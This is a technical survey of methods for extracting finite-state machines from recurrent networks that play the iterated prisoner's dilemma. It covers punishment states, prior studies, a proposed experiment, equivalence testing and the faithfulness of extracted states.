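Evolution produced sinks most often when the partner defected about 65 per cent of the time. For any defection rate between 35 and 85 per cent, the most common result was a machine with exactly one sink. Random transitions would give a machine only 1/18 of a sink on average. Reinforcement learning usually produced no sinks, and it produced them most often when the partner always defected. Both methods rarely produced sinks against tit-for-tat.

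Sinks had little effect on scores. Evolved machines with sinks scored about one point more per match than those without, while reinforcement-learning machines with sinks scored 1.3 points less.

Pipes suggests that a sink gives a machine a stable response to erratic behaviour. Sinks that defect have a simpler explanation. A partner that moves at random does not react to anything, so defection is the better choice in every round, whatever the partner's defection rate. A machine that settles in an always-defecting state is playing as well as possible against such a partner. It is not punishing in any useful sense, because it cannot change the partner's behaviour.

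The higher count of sinks for evolution does not show that evolution produces more permanent punishment, because Pipes's evolved machines are in Mealy form and the reinforcement-learning machines are in Moore form. A Moore sink always cooperates or always defects, but a Mealy sink can also play tit-for-tat forever, since tit-for-tat needs only one Mealy state. Some of the evolved sinks may therefore still respond to the opponent's moves.

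A sink may also have no effect on play. Every machine that Pipes selected, with or without a sink, scored 150 against tit-for-tat, the result of cooperating in all 50 rounds. The partner never defected in those matches, so a machine would never have entered a sink that only a defection could lead to.

### Whether a graph can punish

One can object that "punishment" attributes a motive to a graph. A person who punishes usually intends to make someone suffer for a wrong or to change their behavior. A transition table contains only states and transitions, and "the machine defects after a defection" describes the transition without implying any intention.

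"Punish" can name a function, as "valve" does for part of a pump. A state punishes in this sense if it makes defection unprofitable for the partner, which we can calculate from the machine's transition table, the payoffs and the discount factor δ. Garrido-Merchán uses the word this way when explaining that tit-for-tat needs more patience than grim trigger because tit-for-tat punishes less.

This reply justifies the word, but it makes punishment depend on δ and the payoffs as well as the graph. The two-state table for tit-for-tat passes the test at δ = 0.7 and fails it at δ = 0.6. With the standard payoffs, Pavlov and the one-round punisher fail at every δ below 1. It is therefore clearer to use "punishment state" for what the graph shows, and to say that the state deters defection only after calculating this for a stated δ and set of payoffs.

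Passing the test does not explain why training produced the state. Suppose a learner meets two kinds of partner equally often, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects, with δ at 0.9. Grim trigger earns 30 against tit-for-tat and 9 against the defector, averaging 19.5. Always cooperating averages 15 and always defecting averages 12, so training would favour grim trigger over both.

Yet the machine's punishment state never deters defection in this training. The tit-for-tat partner never defects first, and the other partner defects whatever happens. The machine acquired the state because a partner that has defected once is certain to defect again, and defecting against it scores 1 instead of 0. The finished machine would deter a partner that could learn from its responses, but neither training partner could learn.

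## What has been recovered from networks in this game

At least two projects have extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but neither used networks that had learned to play for reward. One used networks that predicted a partner's moves, and the other used networks that carried out strategies the researcher had chosen in advance. Researchers have also trained or evolved recurrent players on their payoffs, but describe them mainly by their scores, cooperation rates and resemblance to named strategies.

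### A partner's strategy as a plot

In Taiji and Ikegami's *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998), each player used a small recurrent network to model its partner. The network took the player's last move as input and predicted the partner's next move. To decide what to do, the player used the network to predict the partner's replies to each of the 1,024 possible plans for its own next ten moves, then chose the plan with the highest predicted score. Any machine found in such a network therefore describes the partner's strategy as the player models it, and not the player's own strategy, which comes from the search.

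The player retrained its network after every round on the whole match so far, giving the most weight to recent rounds. At the usual setting, the round played ten rounds earlier had about a third of the weight of the latest one.

Taiji and Ikegami examined what a network had learned by feeding it every possible sequence of eight moves and plotting its outputs, including the ones it fed back to itself as memory. After play against tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats, the points formed the opponent's transition diagram. In the match against tit-for-two-tats, the player cooperated for three rounds after its training moves, then began alternating between defection and cooperation, which tit-for-two-tats never punishes.

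When the player defected, a third partner chose at random between responding as tit-for-tat, with probability 1/3, and as tit-for-two-tats, with probability 2/3. The network's outputs after a defection were spread over the whole range from cooperation to defection. Dividing these outputs with a grid would produce many states, although a few states and a random choice between them are enough to describe the partner.

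The plots are weaker evidence than an extracted table, because Taiji and Ikegami compared them with diagrams they already knew and did not compute transitions from the points. They did check that the network predicted the moves of tit-for-two-tats perfectly. The tit-for-tat result held for almost any opening moves. The rare exceptions, such as all cooperation or all defection, reveal only part of the partner's table.

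When two of these players played each other, both started with a perfect model of tit-for-tat, but cooperation soon broke down and their clear diagrams became indistinct within ten rounds. One player's model was briefly deterministic again around round 18 before becoming indistinct once more. After 210 rounds both players defected permanently, each with a model of a partner that always defects. Smaller networks reached this outcome in 90 rounds.

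Taiji and Ikegami trace the disorder to the large number of different networks that fit the same record of play about equally well. Each new round could make a player switch from one such model to another. When Taiji and Ikegami used finite automata as the models instead, several cooperative outcomes were stable, because a player could stop learning once its model was nearly perfect.

A player that retrains after every round also stores some of the match's history in its weights. A finite-state machine that exactly matched the network at round 18 would not capture that history, and it would be out of date by round 19. Extraction from a learning player therefore has to start from a frozen copy of its weights.

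### Machines recovered from weights alone

Crayton tested whether a language model could use a recurrent network's weights to work out what the network does. Each network implemented a machine that Crayton already knew. It had 1,218 weights, 1,024 of which connected its 32 hidden units to one another. The language model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model, which could reply only once to each question and had no tools.

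| Task | What the language model had to produce | Successful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The network's moves after 15 short histories | 34 of 36 |
| Read | The machine that the network implements | 62 of 66 |
| Write | An optimal policy, stated as a machine | 20 of 20 |
| Write | The same, as a list of non-zero weights | 18 of 20 |
| Write | The same, with every weight in full | 13 of 20 |
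| Repair | A correction to a network with one wrong output | 4 of 18 |

The reading task is the closest to extraction. A reply succeeded if its machine agreed with the network after every sequence of up to ten partner moves. Of the 62 successful machines, 61 were identical to the smallest correct machine, except possibly for the names of the states. Only 55 replies had the right number of states, presumably because some of the matching machines had redundant states that minimization removes. One failed reply gave 36 states for a two-state target, and its moves were right for only two rounds.

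Disguising the weights made no measurable difference. On the six machines that Crayton implemented in all three ways, the language model recovered the machine in 16 of 18 cases when the network's structure was visible, and in all 18 cases for both the disguised and the trained networks. The trained group includes only networks that had learned their machine without error, so it omits two larger machines that gradient descent never reproduced exactly.

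Simple statistics of the weights did much worse than the language model. In the undisguised networks, counting the active hidden units gives the number of states, but 22 summary statistics were not enough to distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat. The language model must have used more detailed information.

Crayton also recovered the machines without looking at the weights, using a simple search that adjusted a candidate machine until it matched the network's moves after a limited number of histories. Crayton gave the search the number of states in advance. It recovered one of eight machines with 4 histories, five with 16, six with 64 and all eight with 256. Crayton presents these results as a minimum, since query learning should need fewer histories and does not require the number of states in advance.

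Repairing a network was much harder for the language model than reading its finite-state machine. Crayton changed the move in one state of a good controller, a fault that takes two weight changes to correct. The model's typical correction changed only one weight. It found the shortest history that exposed the fault in five of 18 replies, and it also repaired the network in only two of those five. When the question no longer mentioned "one output", the typical correction changed two weights, but only two of 18 repairs succeeded.

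These results come from one language model, with three replies per question, on very small networks. The 66 reading replies cover only eight different machines. More importantly for extraction, Crayton knew that a small machine existed in every case, which isn't guaranteed for a policy trained by reward.

The writing task bears on reward training in another way. Each question described a two-by-two game and a population of possible partners, each a finite machine with a stated probability. The player does not know which partner it has met. Crayton scored a policy π by its expected discounted payoff V(π) and reported how far it fell short of the best possible value V*:

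ρ = (V* − V(π))/(V* − V_const)

Here V_const is the value of always cooperating or always defecting, whichever is better. An optimal policy has ρ = 0, and a policy no better than a constant one has ρ = 1.

For such a population the optimal policy can be a finite machine, and Crayton used only cases where it had at most 15 states. The optimal policy was a familiar named strategy in only three of the 20 cases, so a network that has learned its task perfectly may contain a machine that nobody has named. The best named strategy typically had a ρ of 0.615, so it captured less than half of the available gain. Some of the partners were random machines, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary tournaments.

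### Recurrent players shaped by their payoffs

The fullest description of such players comes from evolutionary biology. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 networks for 50,000 generations. Each network received both players' payoffs from the last round and output a probability of cooperating. It could have up to ten processing units, each with an optional memory unit that stored its previous value. Every unit carried a penalty, so selection favored memory only when its benefit outweighed that penalty.

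McNally and colleagues tested each network on a fixed set of moves and assigned it to the closest of four types: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. They then examined some networks by hand and found that many in the tit-for-tat group retaliated only after two or more defections. Some resembled grim trigger but needed several defections to trigger them.

Many Pavlov-like networks had an extra threshold that made them switch to constant defection against a partner that defected nearly all the time. The payoffs in this study were 7, 6, 2 and 1, so against constant defection ordinary Pavlov would alternate between 1 and 2 points, averaging 1.5 per round, while a network that has switched earns 2. Pavlov also deters defection better with these payoffs than with the usual ones, since it can sustain cooperation at any δ of 1/4 or more.

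A transition table would show how many defections it takes to cross the threshold and whether cooperation can reset it, which the four-way sorting does not. McNally and colleagues stress that their networks only resemble the named strategies, vary continuously, and often use more rounds of play than those strategies do. The networks also chose their moves at random, with probabilities that never quite reached 0 or 1, so any machine for them would need a probability of cooperating in each state.

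Recurrent networks have been trained by reinforcement learning to play this game since at least 1996, when Sandholm and Crites published *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their players used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each move and favours the move with the higher estimate. Some players kept these estimates in a lookup table indexed by recent rounds, and others used a recurrent network. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Against other learners, the players that did best had lookup tables, longer histories and longer exploration periods.

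A lookup table hardly needs extraction, because each window of recent rounds is already a state and its entry gives the preferred move. Minimization then merges equivalent states. Feed-forward networks that see only the last round hardly need extraction either, because five probabilities of cooperation describe them completely, one for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. Aghajohari and colleagues recognized tit-for-tat from these five numbers. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) follows learners with one round of memory from permanent defection to Pavlov, which is just as easy to recognize. Only a player with a hidden vector can retain information that such a list leaves out.

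### The co-player inference agents

Weis and colleagues trained recurrent agents that are probably the most interesting recent candidates for extraction. Each agent has a 128-number hidden vector and plays 100-round matches. In training, half of its matches are against another learning agent, and half are against a partner with five fixed probabilities of cooperation, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

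Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if Weis and colleagues removed the random partners or told each agent whom it was playing. The researchers explain the cooperation through a chain of further experiments:

1. An agent trained only against random partners learned to work out its partner's strategy during the match and adapt to it, without any change to its weights.
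2. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. It steered the first agent into cooperating on unequal terms and took the larger share of the payoff.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other pushed each other towards cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, than with the other learning method. Agents trained by A2C at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

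The evidence for this account is payoffs and cooperation rates, plotted over training and over the rounds of a match, and experiments that removed one ingredient. Weis and colleagues did not extract finite-state machines. Their curves show that an agent adapts, but several machines could produce the same curve. An agent that stops cooperating with a constant defector might be playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger, or it might have switched to defection after ten rounds in which its partner never responded to its moves. Averages are also ambiguous, since a cooperation rate of one half can mean that agents cooperate half the time in every run, or that they always cooperate in half the runs and never in the rest.

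The random partners also make a small machine less likely. To play ideally against one of them, an agent would have to estimate how often the partner cooperates after each of the four outcomes. It would need to count the partner's cooperations and defections separately for each outcome, and over 100 rounds those eight counts can take a huge number of combinations. The network surely keeps a cruder record, and extraction could show how crude that record is.

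The A2C agents would be easier to study because the network's output alone determines the probability of each move. The other method, predictive policy improvement, uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts the network's initial probabilities towards the move with the better simulated payoff. A finite-state machine that describes only those initial probabilities would omit this planning.

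### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have extracted a finite-state machine from a recurrent policy trained by reward on this game, although everything needed to do so is available. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* extracts controllers from reward-trained recurrent policies on other tasks, and a match against an unknown partner from a fixed population is the same kind of task. Recent work on what players represent internally has examined a different kind of player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter language model as it plays against five fixed strategies.

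A first experiment should use partners for which the best policy is known, such as an equal mix of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. As calculated earlier, at a δ of 0.9 grim trigger does better against this mix than always cooperating or always defecting, though another strategy does slightly better than grim trigger.

| Player's strategy | Payoff against tit-for-tat | Payoff against always defect | Average |
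|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Defect until the partner cooperates once, then cooperate for good | 29.3 | 10 | 19.65 |

The last strategy is the best possible. The partner's first move reveals what kind of partner it is, so the player can safely defect in the first round. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the player accepts one round of retaliation and cooperates from then on. The strategy has two states and is grim trigger with the two moves swapped. It has no punishment state because it never switches from cooperation to defection.

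Its advantage over grim trigger is less than one per cent, so a trained network's scores would hardly show which of the two it had learned, even though the two machines play differently from the first move. Adding grim trigger as a third, equally common partner would change which strategy scores best, because an opening defection would then lose far more points than it gained.

Reward also leaves parts of the machine undetermined. In these matches, a player that follows the best strategy never meets a partner that defects first and cooperates later, so networks with equal scores could respond to such a partner differently. The experimenter should mark which transitions occurred in training and treat the others as arbitrary results of a particular run until they appear in several runs.

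Later conditions could use the random partners of Weis and colleagues, and then other learning agents. Garrido-Merchán argues that a reported cooperation rate is a property of the combination of learning algorithm, memory and discount factor, so all three should stay fixed while the partners change. Each condition needs two versions, one where the network observes only its partner's moves and one where it observes both players' moves. Comparing them would show, for example, whether a network that learns Pavlov uses its hidden vector to track the parity of defections or chooses its move from the last round alone. A feed-forward network trained on the same matches would show how much of the play requires no memory.

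The A2C runs differed so much that twenty training runs per condition, each from different random initial weights, seems a sensible minimum. Marzouk warns that the way a network was trained biases any test of an extraction method. If a single run yields a simple machine, that could be due to chance in training as easily as to a good method. Runs that yield sprawling machines or no machine also belong in the results.

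A single recurrent layer of 32 units would match Crayton's design. Networks of that size that implement known machines could serve as a control, and the experimenter should drop any extraction method that fails on them. After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights and apply two different methods. Query learning would build one machine from the network's more likely move after each history. A quantized bottleneck like Koul and colleagues' would build another from the hidden vectors and preserve the probabilities. If the two minimized machines coincide, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

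The tests should include matches against partners absent from training, comparisons of the machine's and the network's moves after every history up to a fixed length, and histories in which the experimenter overrides one of the network's own moves. Repeating the extraction with matches of 10, 50 and 200 rounds would also help. A network whose strategy is a small machine should give the same states each time. If the number of states keeps growing with match length, the network is probably counting or estimating something, and a small diagram would describe only its play in the opening rounds.

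## Whether machine and network act alike after every history

A researcher can compare an extracted machine with its network in four ways. From weakest to strongest, the comparison can show that:

1. both earn the same return in the same matches
2. both choose the same move in a large share of rounds
3. both choose the same move after every history up to some length
4. the network implements a known finite machine, which minimizes to the same machine as the extracted one

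Equal returns are weak evidence that the machine and network act alike. For example, two players that alternate between C and D, one starting with C and the other with D, never choose the same move in the same round. Yet both earn 400 points in 100 rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

The share of moves on which the machine and network agree is more informative, but a high share can still mislead. If they agree on 99 per cent of moves and their disagreements are independent, the probability that they agree throughout a 100-round match is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

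Errors can also come in long runs. Suppose the network plays tit-for-tat and the extracted machine is grim trigger. If the partner defects only in round 20, both defect in round 21. The network then returns to cooperation, while the machine stays in its absorbing state and outputs the wrong move in all 79 remaining rounds. If one match in 79 contains such a defection and the others contain none, the two again agree on 99 per cent of moves, but now almost 99 per cent of the matches are free of errors. The share of error-free matches is therefore worth reporting as well.

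These figures apply when the machine and the network receive the same partner moves. If the machine plays its own matches against a partner that reacts, one defection that the network would not have made can provoke retaliation, and the two then face different histories.

Marzouk adds that a fair comparison should count states, because a large enough machine can fit any finite set of histories perfectly. A tree with a separate state for each history of up to ten moves would match any deterministic network to that depth, but it would have 2,047 states.

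The fourth comparison requires knowing which machine the network implements, as Crayton did, so it is not available for a network trained by reward.

### Defections that never occur

When two players cooperate in every round, their histories contain only cooperation (C). Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov all play C after every such history. A transition table built from these matches has no entry for a partner's defection, so minimization merges everything into one cooperating state, whichever of the four strategies the network plays. On the same recordings, this machine matches every move the network made and so gets the same return. A second extraction method would probably find the same single state, so agreement between the methods would not show that the machine acts like the network after a defection.

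The missing entries matter because two tit-for-tat players may never retaliate during a match, yet the prospect of retaliation deters each of them from defecting.

Adding a few random defections to the partner's play helps less than one might expect. The table gives the average share of 100 rounds in which a machine that always cooperates makes the same move as each of four other strategies. The partner defects at random with a fixed probability, and each strategy takes only the partner's moves as input.

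| Strategy | Partner never defects | Partner defects in 1% of rounds | Partner defects in 50% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 99.0% | 50.5% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 100% | 99.99% | 75.5% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 63.4% | 2.0% |
| Pavlov | 100% | 71.7% | 50.5% |

When the opponent defects in 1 per cent of rounds, a machine that never punishes still agrees with tit-for-tat on 99 per cent of moves. Tit-for-two-tats is even harder to detect because it punishes only after two consecutive defections. The probability of defections in any two consecutive rounds is 0.01², so the strategy punishes about once in 10,000 rounds, or in roughly one 100-round match in a hundred. A recording of 100 such matches has a 38 per cent chance of containing no punishment.

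When the partner defects half the time, grim trigger is nearly always in its defecting state, so a machine that always defects would agree with it on 98 per cent of moves. Marzouk describes test sets drawn uniformly at random as common in the extraction literature, and in this game such sets make the partner defect half the time, as in the last column. The share of matching moves therefore means little unless the researcher also states which histories were tested.

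### A rare event in Breakout

Koul and colleagues ran into a similar problem in Breakout, where the discretized network lost about half its score because of poor reconstruction in rare situations. In one such situation, the player has just cleared the first board and must press the fire button to continue. The discretized network did not press it and waited until the game timed out.

Without that single action, the machine scored none of the points that the original network would have gone on to score. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a rare defection could cause a similar loss by sending the machine, but not the network, into an absorbing state.

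Koul and colleagues had already tried to vary their Atari recordings. In each one, they let the network play normally for a random number of steps and then replaced its choice with a random action 30 per cent of the time. They found that this made the bottlenecks more robust, but it did not solve the problem in Breakout, probably because random actions mostly produce small departures from ordinary play, whereas clearing a board takes a long stretch of good play.

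In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a random choice between the two moves matches the network's own choice half the time, so replacing 30 per cent of its moves with random ones would reverse about 15 per cent of them. If the partner always cooperates, changing only the network's moves doesn't show how it responds to a defection, so the partner's moves need random changes too. Even then, noise is a good way to find responses to short patterns but not to long ones. If an otherwise cooperative partner defects 15 per cent of the time, the probability that it defects in all of any ten given rounds is about six in a billion.

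### Scripted defections and complete enumeration

A more direct remedy is to script the partner's moves. Useful scripts include a single defection early or late in a long run of cooperation, and runs of two, three and ten defections, each followed by a return to cooperation. One match per script is enough if the network is deterministic.

The researcher can test every short history. Counting the empty history, there are 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 histories of up to d partner moves, or 2,047 for d = 10. Each non-empty history extends a shorter one by a single move, so the test takes 2,046 updates of the hidden vector. If the network also observes its own moves and the researcher sets those too, there are four possible observations per round and about 1.4 million histories of up to ten rounds.

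This enumeration covers only the start of a match. A network that estimates how cooperative its partner is might defect in response to a defection in round 3 but keep cooperating after one in round 60. Repeating the test after 50 rounds of cooperation would reveal this difference, but would require running another 2,047 histories.

For longer histories, the researcher has to sample. Marzouk proposes a method of generating training data that would also suit testing. It collects a fixed number of histories leading to each state of the machine, then adds random continuations. Rarely visited states, such as the defecting state of tit-for-two-tats, would then be tested as much as common ones.

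### How long a separating history can be

If two finite machines are of known size, testing them on every history up to a certain length is enough to determine whether they always act alike. Marzouk cites the classical result that if two minimal machines with k states each differ, they act differently after some history of at most 2k − 1 moves.

Much as in minimization, we pool the 2k states of both machines, group them by action, and then repeatedly split the groups by looking one move further ahead. Once a step splits no group, no later step will, so each step before that adds at least one group. The number of groups starts at two and can't exceed 2k, so the splitting takes at most 2k − 2 steps, which is within the bound.

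If two five-state machines act alike after every history of up to nine moves, they act alike after every longer history too, so agreement on all 2,047 histories of up to ten moves proves them equivalent. For two 15-state machines the bound is 29 moves, which means checking about a billion histories. If both machines' tables are available, it is much faster to run the machines side by side and check each pair of states they reach, because there are at most 225 pairs.

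The bound does not establish that a machine and a network act alike after every history, because nobody knows how many states the network would need. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that no finite set of tests is enough in that case. If the longest test has N moves, a system can pass every test and still behave differently after move N. For instance, the 21-state approximation of go-by-majority matches the real strategy after every history of up to 20 moves.

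Engineers who test hardware and software usually deal with this by assuming a maximum number of states. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests in one standard procedure, the W-method, grows in proportion to

n² × pᵉ⁺¹

where n is the number of states in the known machine, p is the number of possible observations and e is the number of extra states that the tested system might have. With two observations, each extra state doubles the number of tests, so allowing for ten extra states multiplies it by 1,024. Vaandrager and Melse consider a small e unrealistic in practice, because a single additional yes-or-no variable can double a system's states. A hidden vector of 32 real numbers leaves room for far more.

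Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far an unexpected state can be from the known ones, instead of how many unexpected states there are. In tit-for-two-tats, the empty history, D and DD lead to the three known states. Suppose every state of the network can be reached by one of these histories followed by at most two more moves. Only 15 histories fit that description, so the network has at most 15 states, 12 of them extra. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method's tests for two extra states cover all such networks, even those with 12 extra states.

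The assumption fails for the kind of machine Edward Moore called a combination lock. An example would be a network that plays tit-for-two-tats unless its partner opens with one particular sequence of ten moves. A long handshake learned in training could work this way.

### Limits on any general test

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, even with access to the network's weights, no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent. The networks in this proof are language models, which assign probabilities to strings. Their units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

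The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. A network of this kind can simulate any program, with one hidden unit staying at zero until the program stops. The network is built to match a one-state automaton while that unit is zero, so it matches the automaton on strings of every length only if the program never stops. The proof needs only one input symbol, and the analogous question in this game is whether a network will cooperate forever with a partner that always cooperates.

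Marzouk's thesis, which presents the same results, also shows that comparing a machine with a network on inputs up to a given length is EXP-hard, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

These results are less discouraging for trained networks. The simulated program keeps its memory in the digits of the hidden units' values, which requires unlimited precision. A network that runs at fixed precision has finitely many possible hidden vectors, so it can in principle be compared with a machine after every history, although a complete search would usually take far too long. The results also describe only the worst case, so typical trained networks may still be easy to compare.

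An approximate comparison can be easier. Marzouk shows that an algorithm can decide whether the probabilities two models assign to the same string ever differ by more than a chosen amount, provided each model's probabilities add up to one over all strings. The search can stop because the remaining strings eventually become too improbable for their probabilities to differ by that much.

The continuation probability δ allows a similar cutoff in this game. If machine and network agree after every history of up to d moves, they can differ only in matches that last at least d + 2 rounds, which occur with probability δᵈ⁺¹. At δ = 0.5 and a depth of ten, that is 0.05 per cent of matches. At δ = 0.9 it is 31 per cent, and reducing it to below 1 per cent would require checking all histories to a depth of 43, about 18 trillion in total.

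### Networks that learned parity

Some networks behave correctly on sequences far longer than any they were trained on. To find out why, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. Pavlov follows this rule when it observes only its partner's moves, if 1 stands for a partner's defection and "even" means cooperate.

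The main network had one layer of 100 units and trained on every sequence of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the training data, van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine by treating hidden vectors that lay very close together as one state. The machine developed in three stages:

1. At first it had few states, and its outputs were random.
2. It grew into a tree that fitted the training sequences by giving them separate states.
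3. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the machine had become finite, the network was correct on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

Their explanation relies on continuity. If two sequences require the same outputs from then on, and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden vector towards that sequence's vector reduces the error. Vectors that require different future outputs should not merge. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Many redundant states remained, but minimization reduced the final machine to the two states required for parity.

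Hidden vectors merged only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network still fitted its training data but did no better than chance on sequences of length 100. Two networks can therefore agree on every short history but differ greatly on longer ones. Their hidden vectors can help distinguish them, because if every further move leads to a vector that already occurred after some shorter history, the network behaves like a finite machine in matches of any length. In practice the vectors only nearly coincide, and small differences could add up, so long test matches are still useful.

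Van Rossem and Saxe also argue that the learned machine is guaranteed to be correct if the training data include every sequence whose length is at most the number of states in the task's own machine. This guarantee depends on their account of merging. If the learned machine has many more states than the task requires, it can agree with the task's machine on all of these short sequences and still differ on longer ones.

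The experiments gave similar results for tasks based on random finite machines and for a different activation function. However, these networks were trained on the correct answers for every sequence up to a fixed length. A policy trained by reward may rarely encounter some histories, and training then does not push the hidden vectors for those histories to merge correctly.

### Forgiveness at random

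The comparison is different for a policy that chooses some moves at random. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates with a fixed probability q after its partner defects. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* calls this probability "forgiveness".

The payoffs limit how large q can be without making defection profitable. In a very long match, steady cooperation earns a partner 3 points per round. There are two other plans to consider:

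- Constant defection earns 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4q. This is no better than 3 if q is at most 1/2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 in one round and an average of 3q in the next. The total, 5 + 3q, is no better than 6 if q is at most 1/3.

The highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is 1/3. A network that forgives at this rate defects with probability 2/3 after its partner defects. If the extraction keeps only the most likely move, it produces plain tit-for-tat, which cooperates again only after the partner does. Koul and colleagues' tables have this limitation because they list one action per state, even though fine-tuning matches the network's full probabilities.

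Testing more histories does not reveal the loss, because the machine's move is the network's most likely move after every history. But the two play very differently. When two copies of the network are cooperating and one defects by accident, each defection leads to another with a probability of 2/3, so cooperation returns after an average of two retaliatory defections. After the same accident, two copies of the extracted machine alternate between cooperation and defection for the rest of the match. Against a partner that always defects, the network cooperates in about a third of rounds, while the machine cooperates only in the first.

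To avoid this loss, the researcher should keep each state's probability of cooperation and report the largest difference in that probability between the machine and the network over all the histories tested. The difference between generous tit-for-tat and the tit-for-tat machine is 1/3 after every history that ends with the opponent defecting and zero after all others.

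## Whether the machine's states are the network's own

Two networks can make the same moves in every match and still have different hidden states. Suppose both play tit-for-tat and observe only the partner's moves. The first network's hidden vector has a single number, which is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. The second network's hidden vector has the same number and another that grows by 0.01 each time the partner defects. Both networks choose their moves using only the first number, so query learning builds the same two-state machine from each, even though the second network also keeps a running count of defections.

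Internal correspondence requires the machine's states to match distinctions that the network computes and uses. The two-state machine meets this standard for both networks, because the count has no effect on play. It fits a third network less well. That network also plays tit-for-tat, but it stores the partner's last move in one unit after odd rounds and in another after even rounds, and a clock unit determines which one it reads. Its play therefore depends on a clock that the machine lacks.

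The book section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN means discrete-time recurrent neural network) lists the conditions under which a network behaves as a given machine. Each state needs its own region of hidden vectors, and the regions must not overlap. The initial vector must lie in the start state's region. The network must play a state's move from every vector in that state's region, and each observation must then lead to a vector in the region of the next state in the machine's table.

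All three networks meet these conditions with two regions, because the conditions allow anything to vary inside a region. The conditions also don't tie a state to a particular unit. *Differentiable Exact Learning* shows that in networks with purely linear updates, one can multiply the hidden vector by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. The network's actions stay the same, but each unit may then hold a mixture of the old values.

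### How extraction can misrepresent the network

Researchers often fine-tune a network after inserting a quantized bottleneck, so the machine they extract describes the fine-tuned network, not necessarily the original. Suppose the original plays grim trigger, observes both players' moves and remembers the partner's defection in its hidden vector. If the bottleneck degrades that memory, fine-tuning could restore the same play by making the network rely on its own previous defection, which is part of the observation. The extracted machine would still give the original's moves correctly, but the fine-tuned network would mislead anyone using it to find where the original stores the partner's defection. To help detect this, researchers can also extract a machine before fine-tuning and compare the two networks' codes on the same histories.

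A bottleneck's training does not depend on whether the network uses a difference between hidden vectors. The bottleneck would probably drop a count that has no effect on play if the count grew in steps of 0.01. If it grew in steps of 1, the count would dominate the hidden vector and take up most of the codes. A distinction among the codes is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that distinction.

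Minimization removes such surplus codes, but Danesh, Koul and colleagues argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021) that it also makes machines harder to understand. In Pong, minimization reduced 383 states to 3, and a single state then covered very different moments of the game. That alone is not a strong objection, since moments that look different to a person may be the same to the network.

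The results for Boxing are more worrying. Before minimization, the machine had 1,274 states and no decision points (states where the next state depends on the observation), so it ran through a fixed sequence of actions. The minimized machine had 19 states, all of them decision points, which made the fixed sequence look like a policy that reacts to the game.

Missing table entries can produce this effect. In an invented example, a network repeats C, C, D regardless of its partner's moves, and in the only recordings the partner happens to repeat C, D, C.

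| Code | Move | Next code if partner plays C | Next code if partner plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ (start) | C | k₂ | Not recorded |
| k₂ | C | Not recorded | k₃ |
| k₃ | D | k₁ | Not recorded |

Both k₁ and k₂ play C, and no entry in the transition table conflicts with merging them. The machine stays in the merged state after the partner plays C, moves to k₃ after a D, and returns from k₃ after a C. This is tit-for-tat with one entry missing, even though the network it was extracted from never responds to its partner.

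Minimization can also change how well a machine plays. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, Danesh and colleagues found that the score fell after minimization from 204.9 to 147 in one setting and from 180.4 to 165 in another. Minimization should preserve play on the recorded transitions, but the task varies at random, so the machine probably met combinations of state and observation that were not in the recordings. A merged state would then use a transition recorded for a different state. Danesh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

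### Branches that make no difference to the score

Danesh and colleagues prefer to start from the unminimized machine and shorten only the stretches where nothing depends on the observation. For Bowling, this left 5 decision points out of 630 states. They then used what they call functional pruning to test whether the remaining branches mattered. At each decision point, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirected the machine to the most used branch. They made each removal permanent if the score held up.

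In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point and left the scores essentially unchanged. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points and still scored 1,820 without them. Policies trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm gave the same result.

In Pong, one machine entered one of three loops at the start of each point. The loop depended on the ball's starting position, which differed so slightly between odd and even points that the images were almost identical. The network distinguished the two cases, but it won just as easily when it always took the same loop.

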